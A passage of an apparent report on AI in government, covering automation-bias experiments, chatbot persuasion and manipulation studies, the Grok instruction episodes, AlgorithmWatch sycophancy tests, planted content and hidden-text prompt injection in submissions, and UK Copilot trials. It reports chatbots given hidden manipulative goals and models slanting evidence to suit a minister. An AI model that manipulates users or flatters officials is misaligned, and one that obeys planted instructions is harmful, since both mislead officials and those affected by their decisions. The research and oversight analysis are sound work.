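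The cadets were also better at the task before anyone advised them, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, which is close to guessing. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill measured this way doesn't seem to explain it, even though people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and high-stakes decisions explains the difference. The study had no untrained cadets for comparison, so the academy may instead admit people who are harder to sway. The comparison group came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. The cadets volunteered from one compulsory course and earned a little course credit, and just under half of those invited took part. They were also students, and the targets they identified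 were imaginary. Serving officers who have worked with a targeting tool for months might trust it more, or might have learned where it fails.

### Correcting an AI's figures

Much office work involves checking details that software has extracted from a document, and a larger experiment used a task closer to this. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. (A scope is a category of emissions.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves so that they could control the errors.

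Each participant checked ten tables. The first three statements were either all right or all wrong, and the researchers measured performance on the other seven, of which four were wrong. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a statement, while the rest only had to mark it as incorrect. The researchers also offered half the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%.

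Participants who had to enter a correction accepted more wrong figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as evidence that people correct an AI less when doing so takes effort. But these participants also rejected fewer right figures, so the extra work discouraged mistaken corrections as well as good ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared in an analysis that controlled for other factors.

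The experiment suggests that requiring officials to write a justification when they override a tool, but not when they accept its recommendation, would reduce overrides in general. With an accurate tool, this could prevent more mistakes than it causes, but officials would also accept more of the tool's errors. An agency could avoid favoring either choice by asking for a short reason in both cases.

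The type of error made a bigger difference. Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the definitions in the instructions, even though these appeared at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% accepted one correct figure that would look wrong to someone who didn't understand the rules. Officials spend much of their time applying rules, so an experiment that includes only obvious factual errors may make human review look better than it is.

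People with unfavourable attitudes to AI were more accurate than enthusiasts because they caught more errors. More than half the figures in the scored part of the task were wrong, which favoured distrust, so this result is not a reason for agencies to recruit sceptics. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, which would reduce their accuracy much more with a tool that was right 95% of the time. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, also found that users who trusted the chatbot did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

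How people rate an adviser may not predict their decisions, either. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that participants judged AI advisers more rational and trustworthy than human ones, but their decisions about donating money were no different.

### Caseworkers and judges with language models

Researchers have begun to run LLM experiments with people who do the work for a living. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested caseworkers at nonprofits who help people claim benefits such as food stamps. The researchers wrote 770 difficult multiple-choice questions that a client's situation might raise, and experts verified the answers. They randomly assigned caseworkers in Los Angeles to answer with or without a chatbot's suggestions, and varied the accuracy of those suggestions.

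Caseworkers without suggestions answered only 49% of the questions correctly. Nava, the company that built the chatbot, says 125 caseworkers took part in the trial. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a summary of the evaluation, reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. If that is a relative increase, it would raise the score from 49% to about 69%.

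An average of this kind combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), apparently describing the same trial, says that accurate chatbots can help caseworkers with factual questions. An agency would therefore need to know how accurate its own chatbot is on hard cases before expecting a similar gain. The result also concerns advisers, not officials. Claimants can appeal when an official wrongly refuses them, but a family may never apply if an adviser wrongly says it doesn't qualify.

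The largest experiment with judges took place in working courts in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the country's judiciary to build an assistant called JudgeGPT and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. The first group received the assistant and training in how to use it, the second received access to AI and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, the experiment covered about half the country's trial judges, and only about a quarter had ever used an LLM.

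The first two groups both had AI, so the difference between them shows what the tailored training added. Judges who received it were more likely to adopt the assistant and used it more, but Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), which reproduces a news report on the trial, says that training reduced the proportion of inappropriate delegation.

This is encouraging evidence from real judges, but it concerns which tasks they delegate to the assistant. Over-reliance depends on what they do when its answer is wrong. A judge might properly ask for relevant precedents and then cite one that doesn't exist. To measure over-reliance, researchers would need to check the answers judges used against the law and the case file.

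### What the remedies gained and cost

One common proposal is to make officials decide before they see the advice. This is an example of a "cognitive forcing function", a feature that makes people think about a case before they accept a recommendation. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites an experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, which found that such features can reduce over-reliance. They do not always prevent it, however. Every participant in the aircraft experiments answered first, and the young members of the public still followed an estimated 18.2% of the AI's wrong recommendations on images they could check.

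Requiring officials to make their own decision before they see the tool's output also takes time in every case, including the many in which the tool is right. For a risk score, this may add a few minutes, because the official has to read the file anyway. For an interview summary, the official would have to read the whole transcript first. If officials are reluctant to change an answer they have given, they may accept fewer wrong recommendations but reject more right ones.

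Explanations have worked less well. In the experiment in the previous section, they did not help participants catch the AI's errors. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants monitored drones that explained their decisions. Participants answered 62.5% of questions about the mission correctly when the drone had decided correctly, but only 23% when it had decided wrongly. The researchers concluded that explanations had made automation bias worse, but this comparison does not show how participants would have done without them.

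An explanation can help if it gives the official something to check, such as a link from each sentence of a summary to its source passage, but it can do harm if it only makes the conclusion sound more reasonable. Kahn and colleagues draw a similar lesson from a review by Romeo and Conti, who favour designs that prompt people to verify an output independently.

Warnings about accuracy sometimes change how much people rely on a tool, but they don't identify which outputs are wrong. The West Point cadets switched answers in 8.5% of rounds when the source was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing testing. For the young members of the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets' caution would have led them to reject good advice as well as bad. A general warning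 on a government tool has the same drawback. A warning attached to particular outputs, such as text from a scanned page that the software read poorly, would direct an official's attention to the cases that need it.

People may also fail to apply what they learn from experience about a tool's accuracy. In the emissions experiment, starting with three wrong figures instead of three right ones did not meaningfully change how participants handled the next seven. The Dutch participants mostly disregarded a claim of 95% accuracy. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also cite a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which an algorithm's predictions about reoffending did not significantly change people's decisions, even when feedback showed them that the algorithm was highly accurate.

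Accountability is harder to test because a short survey cannot reproduce an appeal or a disciplinary hearing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that automation bias seems to vary with. The emissions experiment used a weaker substitute, the bonus for accuracy, and found no consistent effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been trying their best, or that the bonus was too small. If people miss errors because they don't understand the rules, rewarding or punishing them will not help much. The Dutch scandal may have been a much stronger form of accountability, but any improvement came after serious harm to the families.

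Training has shown the most promising result among real decision-makers. Pakistani judges who received it used the assistant more and were less likely to delegate to it inappropriately. Training takes staff time and has to fit the tool.

### What short, low-stakes tasks cannot show

The tool was wrong unusually often in most of these experiments. The aircraft recommendations were right or wrong at random, and four of the seven scored emissions figures were wrong. A tool in routine use might be wrong in one case in 20, and people find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This may help explain why Skitka's students, whose aid was right 94% of the time, followed most of its wrong prompts. Alon-Barkat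 and Busuioc likewise expect that officials could defer more after long experience with a tool that performs well.

Low stakes can distort the results in the other direction, by exaggerating automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that five of the studies that found automation bias paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Three studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it, and four others with experts found none. Online workers often earn more by finishing quickly, so some of what looks like trust in AI may be a lack of effort. Officials care more about getting a case right, but targets may also push them to work quickly.

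It is unclear how those targets affect reliance. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, some experiments have found that people rely more on automation under time pressure, while others have found that they rely on it less. Having seven seconds to identify an aircraft is also a different kind of pressure from having a backlog that lasts for months.

The experiments also focus on commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants in the aircraft task always gave an answer before any advice arrived, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure what people miss when a tool gives no advice. The school-board and emissions tasks put all the evidence on one screen, so nobody had to decide whether to open another document. In casework, most over-reliance may occur when officials make that decision.

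An agency could run a more realistic test by mixing closed cases with well-established outcomes into officials' ordinary work over several months, with a few errors planted in the tool's output for those cases. The agency would need to tell officials that such tests take place, without saying which cases are tests, and make sure that no test decision reached a real applicant.

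## Experiments and tests of manipulation

In the previous section's experiments, the tool usually gave a single piece of advice. A chatbot can also argue, answer objections and suggest wording, and whoever writes its instructions can give it an aim that the user doesn't know about. Experiments show that such chatbots can change people's political views, even when people initially disagree with the chatbot. The three main experiments recruited members of the public online rather than officials specifically, though some participants may have worked in government.

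### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 6,923 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, were matched with either a chatbot or a human persuader. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political subject, which showed how much ratings changed without any attempt at persuasion.

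The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours researching them and earned bonuses based on how they did relative to the AI. The chatbots still changed opinions more than any group of humans.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
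| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the chatbots averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Forty-three of the debaters returned after about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, but still trailed it by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over these debaters disappeared.

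The limit also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims they heard had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. At two minutes per claim, an official would need 74 minutes to check 37 claims from a 14-minute conversation.

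Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion in general, and much of it may have been legitimate, since some models were more accurate than the human persuaders. But a user who cannot check a model's claims cannot tell legitimate persuasion from manipulation.

In a separate experiment, the effect extended to donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a chatbot or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the chatbot raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

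Most of the change in opinion faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 rated their views again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less when an official signs a decision on the same day as the conversation.

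### A chatbot with a hidden goal

The Google DeepMind experiments described earlier came closer to testing manipulation, because the model had a hidden goal. For the public-policy part, Akbulut and colleagues recruited 3,603 people from crowd-working platforms. Participants either discussed a policy, such as reform of India's farm subsidies, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided cards about it.

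| Public-policy experiments | One-sided cards | Model told not to deceive | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents who changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Willing to sign a petition for the promoted side | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Willing to donate to the promoted side | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Both versions of the model changed more minds and won more signatures than the cards did. The difference in donations could be due to chance, as could the small differences between the two versions of the model. Instructions that forbid deception may therefore do little to reduce a chatbot's influence if it still has a hidden goal.

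Participants also had trouble recognising that the model was arguing for one side. They rated from 1 to 5 whether it had given them "a balanced and objective perspective". The average was above the midpoint for both the version told not to deceive (3.70) and the version told to manipulate (3.50). If an agency asked its staff whether a tool seemed balanced, they could say yes even if it was slanted.

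People were less likely to change their views in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for testing many of them. If the pattern is real, it matters for officials, because a tool that makes them distrust other sources also leaves them less able to check its output.

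The results varied too much by subject to give a single figure for government work. On investment, the odds that a participant changed sides were more than three times as high with either version of the model as with the cards. The version told not to deceive did no better than the cards on health supplements. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures.

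### Tilting the model

A developer can bias a chatbot by adding a few words that the user never sees. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. They recruited 299 Americans through Prolific, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and asked them to act as a city mayor dividing leftover money among four services. Without being told that the chatbot might be biased, participants proposed a budget, discussed it with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, and then submitted a final version.

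The changes were large even when the chatbot's politics were the opposite of the participant's:

| Average change in share of budget (percentage points) | Democrats with conservative chatbot | Republicans with liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Some of these changes might also have happened with a neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, Democrats differed most clearly on education and veterans' services, and Republicans on education and public safety.

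Of the experiments, this one most resembles a government decision, but the mayors were imaginary and had no council or voters to answer to. The model is also several generations old. Newer models may be more persuasive, or they may be less likely to follow instructions to take a side.

About 54% of participants who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but the chatbot seemed to influence them as much as it influenced the others. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from recognising the bias, and the researchers asked about bias only after the conversation. People who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected on a few measures, which is weak evidence for training staff.

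The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things. For example, the conservative chatbot talked more about security, while the liberal one talked about an equitable society. A fact-check would miss this kind of bias, because a slanted selection can consist entirely of true statements.

### Biased writing assistants

Officials also use LLMs to draft letters and briefings, and a writing assistant can influence them without making an argument. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant was biased towards one answer were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that answer as people who wrote without AI, and were more likely to say afterwards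 that they held that opinion.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, reports a similar effect in two later experiments with 2,582 participants. The subjects included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the change.

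One explanation is that people come to believe what they have written. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, suggests another. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they considered. The study was not designed to establish causation. If the second explanation is right, an official drafting a decision letter could agree with every suggested reason for refusing a claim and never think about the reasons for granting it.

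### Grok's instructions and its use in government

A change in instructions can alter a chatbot's behaviour outside the laboratory. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July the company apologised for antisemitic posts by Grok and traced them partly to lines in the chatbot's instructions.

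Both episodes involved the public version of Grok on the social network X, and people quickly noticed the strange replies. A change that only made a chatbot's policy summaries slightly more favourable to one side would be much harder to notice. The customer can also introduce bias, and agencies have altered tools that their own caseworkers use.

US agencies have since started using Grok. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the health department, the Treasury and the government's personnel office use it to varying degrees. The Department of Agriculture is sponsoring xAI's bid for a high-level federal security authorisation. In February, a coalition of more than 30 civic groups objected that Grok's record on accuracy and neutrality was incompatible with the administration's rules for buying AI. None of this shows that Grok has steered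 an agency's decision, and the agencies' versions may have different instructions.

In October 2026 two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House for a briefing on President Trump's use of chatbots. Their letter cites public reports that he spent hours talking to Grok in December 2025. He reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro.

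The letter does not establish what Grok answered or whether the answer affected a decision. Investigators would need the prompts and outputs to find out, and Raskin and Garcia argue that the law on presidential records covers both. The National Archives says agencies should keep AI outputs they rely on in a decision, but it lets each agency judge when that applies.

### Answers that suit the minister

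*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports tests of sycophancy and related biases by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems in Germany and Switzerland. In one test, AlgorithmWatch posed as a policy analyst preparing for a hearing in the German parliament and asked an LLM to answer two emails about regulating AI. One email was from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported.

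The LLM told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and told Merz's office that the evidence favoured caution about sweeping regulation. It expressed medium confidence in both answers. This reversal occurred even though both emails included a request for an evidence-based view that acknowledged uncertainty.

AlgorithmWatch attributes this to the change of politician, and its *Summary* says that details such as a minister's name reversed the answer in some cases, but the two emails also expressed different views. Esken's said that her office supported strong regulation and feared market concentration, while Merz's raised concerns about the burden on companies. The prompt also told the LLM to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The example therefore shows that the LLM adapted its account of the evidence to the combination of a politician and a stated view. Isolating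 the effect of the name would require a paired-prompt test like the one described earlier.

The tests were small. AlgorithmWatch also found cases in which similar changes did not reverse the answer, and some in which the LLM pointed out that it was being asked to support an assumption. The organisation was looking for examples of what can happen and did not estimate how often it does.

In another test, AlgorithmWatch asked LLMs to rate the strength of an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1, changing only the source named in the prompt. In one example, the argument scored 0.78 when attributed to a university economics institute and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The LLM treated it as implausible that the foundation would make this argument. That might be a good reason to check whether the quotation was genuine, but it does not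 make the argument weaker. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously if it came from a former opponent.

These tests matter because some government guidance encourages officials to add context to prompts, such as the name of the minister they are briefing. Little is known about what officials type into chatbots. *New Scientist* obtained seven ChatGPT prompts from Peter Kyle when he was Britain's technology secretary, but the government refused later requests for broader lists. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts, but his ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used them in his official capacity. A court hearing a case about cancelled humanities grants suggested that ChatGPT had supplied the answers officials wanted, which is some sign of the problem in real decisions.

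Germany's federal guidelines already recommend trying several prompts. An official can change the minister's name or view between prompts, and if the tool's account of the evidence also changes, the official knows to go back to the sources.

### Planted content

An outsider can influence an AI research assistant's answers without access to the model or its instructions. When an official asks a question, the assistant searches for relevant pages, copies text from them into its prompt and writes an answer. The outsider can publish pages that match questions officials are likely to ask. If few other pages cover the subject, the planted ones may supply most of the answer.

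People can also manipulate a tool more directly, through the documents they submit to an agency. Before an LLM reads a file, software usually extracts the text and discards the formatting, so the hidden white type described earlier becomes ordinary text. The model receives this text along with the agency's instructions and may not distinguish between them. Submissions can also mislead the model without containing instructions. For example, a lobbyist could submit hundreds of differently worded responses to make one view look common.

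False attribution could make planted content more effective. In the nuclear power example, changing the source alone changed the rating by 0.20, so an outsider might gain by putting a respected institute's name on a weak argument.

Experimental evidence supports the last step, from the summary to the reader. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock search results with or without an AI summary. People who saw a summary reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to its position than people who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but did not have a stronger effect on support for policies. The researchers controlled what the summaries contained, so the experiment does not show how easily an outsider could control their content.

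An audit of planted content would have to measure how often an assistant finds the material and how often it then repeats the false claim. If the assistant found a planted page in 10% of relevant searches and repeated the claim in half of those, 5% of its answers would contain the claim. The result depends heavily on the questions. An auditor who asks about an invented event that only the planted pages mention will get a much higher rate than one who asks officials' usual questions. Auditors also need to separate answers that repeat a false claim from those that mention it to correct it.

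An agency can restrict an assistant to trusted documents for some tasks, as the Home Office does with its policy search, but not for applications and consultation responses, because it has a duty to consider what people send. For these submissions, the agency could compare the extracted text with what is visible on the page and alert staff to anything hidden.

### Would officials resist?

The results of these experiments may exaggerate how easily a chatbot could steer a government decision. The participants mostly had just a chatbot and a few minutes, whereas officials have their own expertise, as well as colleagues and advisers who disagree with one another.

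Expertise may help, but the evidence is indirect. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Because these figures compare AI with human persuaders, they do not show how much knowledge protected people from either. A well-informed survey participant also knows far less than an official who has worked on a subject for years. The West Point cadets in the previous section followed fewer wrong recommendations than the public did, but those recommendations were aircraft labels with no supporting arguments.

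Disagreeing with the chatbot at the start offers little protection. Among participants who initially opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans. The Democrats and Republicans who changed their budgets also did so despite having political reasons to resist.

Caseworkers may be better protected from manipulation than officials who advise on policy. A caseworker can check a chatbot's claim about an applicant against the file, and the law limits which reasons count. A policy adviser who asks about the evidence on AI regulation has no single document to check the answer against. Most of these experiments tested broad questions like this, so their results probably apply better to policy advice than to casework.

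Participants made their decisions alone, so the experiments do not show how much colleagues would help. Hackenburg et al. note that their persuaders were strangers and that people may respond differently to someone they know and trust. A sceptical colleague could be more persuasive than the debaters. But colleagues are a check only if they form their views independently. AlgorithmWatch warns that officials who ask chatbots similar questions may get similar answers and mistake them for a consensus.

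None of the main experiments gave participants a rebuttal from the other side before they decided. A major policy usually goes through lawyers, other departments and outside groups over several months, which gives people time to object and gives a chatbot's influence time to fade. Routine decisions get much less scrutiny. An official who uses a chatbot every day might also renew the effect before it fades. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test repeated conversations. Opposing advice would be less useful if both sides had drafted their advice with the same slanted model.

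## Trials and staff surveys of AI assistants in government offices

Many officials already use LLM assistants at work. *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026) surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA, a British union for public-service managers and professionals, in August and September 2025. Of these, 63% had used AI themselves and another 26% knew of others who had. Among those who had come across AI at work, 75% mentioned its use for processing documents and information, 65% for managing meetings and 55% for writing. Nine in ten reported only basic, personal use.

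These figures represent managers better than caseworkers. Of the respondents whose grade was recorded, about three-quarters were at Grade 7 (a middle-management rank) or above. Members who answer a survey about AI may also be more interested in it than their colleagues are.

*The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites an early 2024 survey by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. It found that 30% of EU public managers used ChatGPT or a similar tool and another 44% planned to. The British survey came about 18 months later and asked about AI in general, so the gap between 30% and 63% doesn't show that Britain is ahead.

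The Commission also keeps an inventory of new technology in public administration, which lists more than 200 uses of generative AI. This total is a count of projects, so it doesn't show how many employees are involved. Helsinki's trial of Microsoft Copilot alone involved 860.

### Unofficial use

Inventories also miss the tools that staff use without telling anyone. Mikalef and colleagues interviewed 31 public servants and experts from eight administrations for the Joint Research Centre between March and November 2025. The administrations included the cities of Copenhagen and Helsinki, Norway's welfare agency, Italy's social security institute and the Commission's digital department. Employees switched between official and commercial tools depending on the task and convenience, often without formal approval, a practice the researchers call "shadow AI".

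Unofficial use of AI tools weakens several safeguards described in earlier sections. An agency can limit its own assistant to trusted documents, but this achieves little if staff take their questions to a public chatbot instead. If a false statement from the chatbot then enters a briefing, the agency may have no record of the prompt or the answer. Unofficial use also complicates trials, because a comparison group without the official tool may be using another one.

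The interviews cannot show how common any of this is, because the researchers chose people with experience of generative AI, many of whom worked on projects that used it. They probably know more about its faults than most officials do, and may also be keener on it.

### Three evaluations of Copilot

In late 2024 the British government began large trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an LLM assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. It can draft and summarise text and search any file the user has permission to open. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers a three-month trial in 12 organisations. Two of those organisations, the Department for Business and Trade and the Department for Work and Pensions, also published their own results, in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365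 Copilot Trial* (2026) respectively. Because the three evaluations overlap, they do not count as independent confirmation of one another.

| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | Department for Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Main evidence | Survey of 7,115 users | 300 diaries, each covering a week | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
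| Reported time saving | 26 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost per use, depending on the task | 19 minutes a day, averaged over eight tasks |
| Check on output quality | Users' opinions | Users' opinions, and blind marking of work from 11 sessions | Users' opinions |
| Users who noticed false information | Not counted | 22% | Not counted |

The headline results of all three evaluations were favourable. In the cross-government trial, 82% of users said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot. At the Department for Business and Trade, 72% were satisfied with it overall, and at the Department for Work and Pensions, 95% were satisfied with its performance.

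### Where the minutes come from

The 26-minute saving reported in the cross-government trial is an average of users' own estimates. Respondents chose a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the researchers used the midpoint of each band except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes. About one in six users noticed no clear saving.

The average for all licence holders was probably lower, because people who did not use Copilot seem to have been less likely to answer the survey. Usage data showed that roughly 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days, but only 2% of survey respondents said they had not used it at all.

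Staff at the Department for Business and Trade recorded each use of Copilot for a week, along with how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without help. Analysts then corrected the savings by counting the time spent as a loss if someone threw the output away or did the task only because they had Copilot. This changed the average result for generating an image from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. The average saving fell from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis, but only from 1.5 hours to 1.3 for drafting documents.

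Multiplying the corrected savings by the number of uses gives a saving of about two hours a week for each person who returned a diary, or 25 minutes per working day, which is very close to the cross-government figure. But both figures are based on people's own estimates, and only about a third of licence holders took part in each study.

The Department for Work and Pensions improved on this by also surveying staff who did not have Copilot. It asked both groups how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. Copilot users reported spending an average of 10 minutes less per task each day. The estimate barely changed when the analysts adjusted for grade, age, job and similar factors, but it rose from 11 minutes to 19 when they adjusted for interest in AI.

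The department prefers the higher figure because keen users may spend longer on some tasks anyway. However, it asked people to recall their initial interest after they had been using Copilot for months. People who had come to like the tool may have remembered being keener than they had been, and adjusting for answers influenced by using the tool can bias the result. Because of this risk, which the department acknowledges, the range from 10 to 19 minutes is a fairer summary than either number alone.

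The 19-minute figure also means something different from the 26-minute figure. It is the average of eight estimates, which range from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for searching. Someone who did all eight tasks in a day would save 155 minutes if the savings added up, but only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour. Either few people do all these tasks daily, or comparing two groups' recollections exaggerates the effect.

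The results for individual tasks also differ. Copilot saved 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings at the Department for Work and Pensions and 9 minutes in the cross-government trial. At the Department for Business and Trade it added an average of 36 minutes per use, though that average comes from only 14 recorded uses.

As with the asylum summaries, some of the time saved may come from less checking. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, staff reported spending less time than usual on quality assurance for 51% of the emails they wrote with Copilot and 48% of the meetings it transcribed or summarised. Some of this reduction was probably harmless, since a tidy draft has fewer spelling mistakes to correct.

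Other users found that checking took longer. One person at the Department for Work and Pensions had to go back over Copilot's results to check that they were relevant, and concluded that doing the work manually would have been better. This user would look less efficient in the survey than a colleague who accepted the same results without reading them.

### Who noticed errors

The cross-government trial aimed partly to find out whether AI tools improve the quality of work, but the researchers had only users' opinions as evidence. Reliability was among the five most common themes in written feedback, though the Government Digital Service does not say how many people raised it. Some participants tried Copilot "agents", versions of the assistant connected to a chosen set of files. When the source was a folder of documents, the agents had difficulty identifying which ones they had used for an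 answer, and without that information an official has to search the folder to verify it.

At the Department for Work and Pensions, 85% of users rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good, and 73% agreed that the tool had improved their work. On a seven-point scale, users also rated the quality of their own work about half a point higher than non-users rated theirs. All of these ratings are staff members' own judgments, so they could be high even if the notes contained mistakes that nobody noticed.

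Interviews at the department suggest that people are more likely to spot Copilot's errors when they know the subject. Users felt most confident when it summarised familiar material, because they could compare the result with what they already knew. But they often avoided using it for tasks in which they had a lot of experience, which shifts its use towards work they are less able to check. Several people said they were more careful with unfamiliar subjects, which may make up for some of the difference.

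Copilot can also replace a human check. One interviewee was pleased to no longer have to ask colleagues for help, which saved everyone time. But a colleague may notice that a question rests on a mistake, and an assistant that tends to agree with its user is less likely to point this out.

Only the Department for Business and Trade counted people who had noticed errors. It asked respondents whether they had encountered "any false or misleading information presented as fact" while using Copilot. Of the 300 respondents, 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% didn't know. Most of the rest gave no answer.

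The 22% depends on both how often the assistant makes errors and how often staff notice them, so it doesn't measure either one alone. If every user in one office received a single false statement and a quarter of them noticed it, 25% of staff would report having seen an error. The figure would be the same in an office where only a quarter of users received a false statement and all of them noticed it, even though staff in the first office missed three-quarters of the errors.

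People who mainly asked Copilot to improve the tone of emails they had already written rarely found invented content in its output. Some interviewees admitted that they did not check every output, especially when they weren't going to share it. Skipping the check seems reasonable for a private note, but the note may later be used to advise someone else.

### Eleven sessions with a marker

The Department for Business and Trade also observed people at work, and these observations are the best evidence on quality in the three evaluations. Six staff with Copilot and five without it each spent up to an hour on fictional assignments. Some analysed a spreadsheet and presented the results on a slide. Others compared two reports and summarised the findings in an email. A second analyst, who did not know who had used Copilot, marked the work out of five.

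| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 4.0 | 2.5 | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s |
| Writing an email | 4.3 | 4.0 | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s |
| Analysing data | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s |
| Making a slide | 1.5 | 5.0 | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s |

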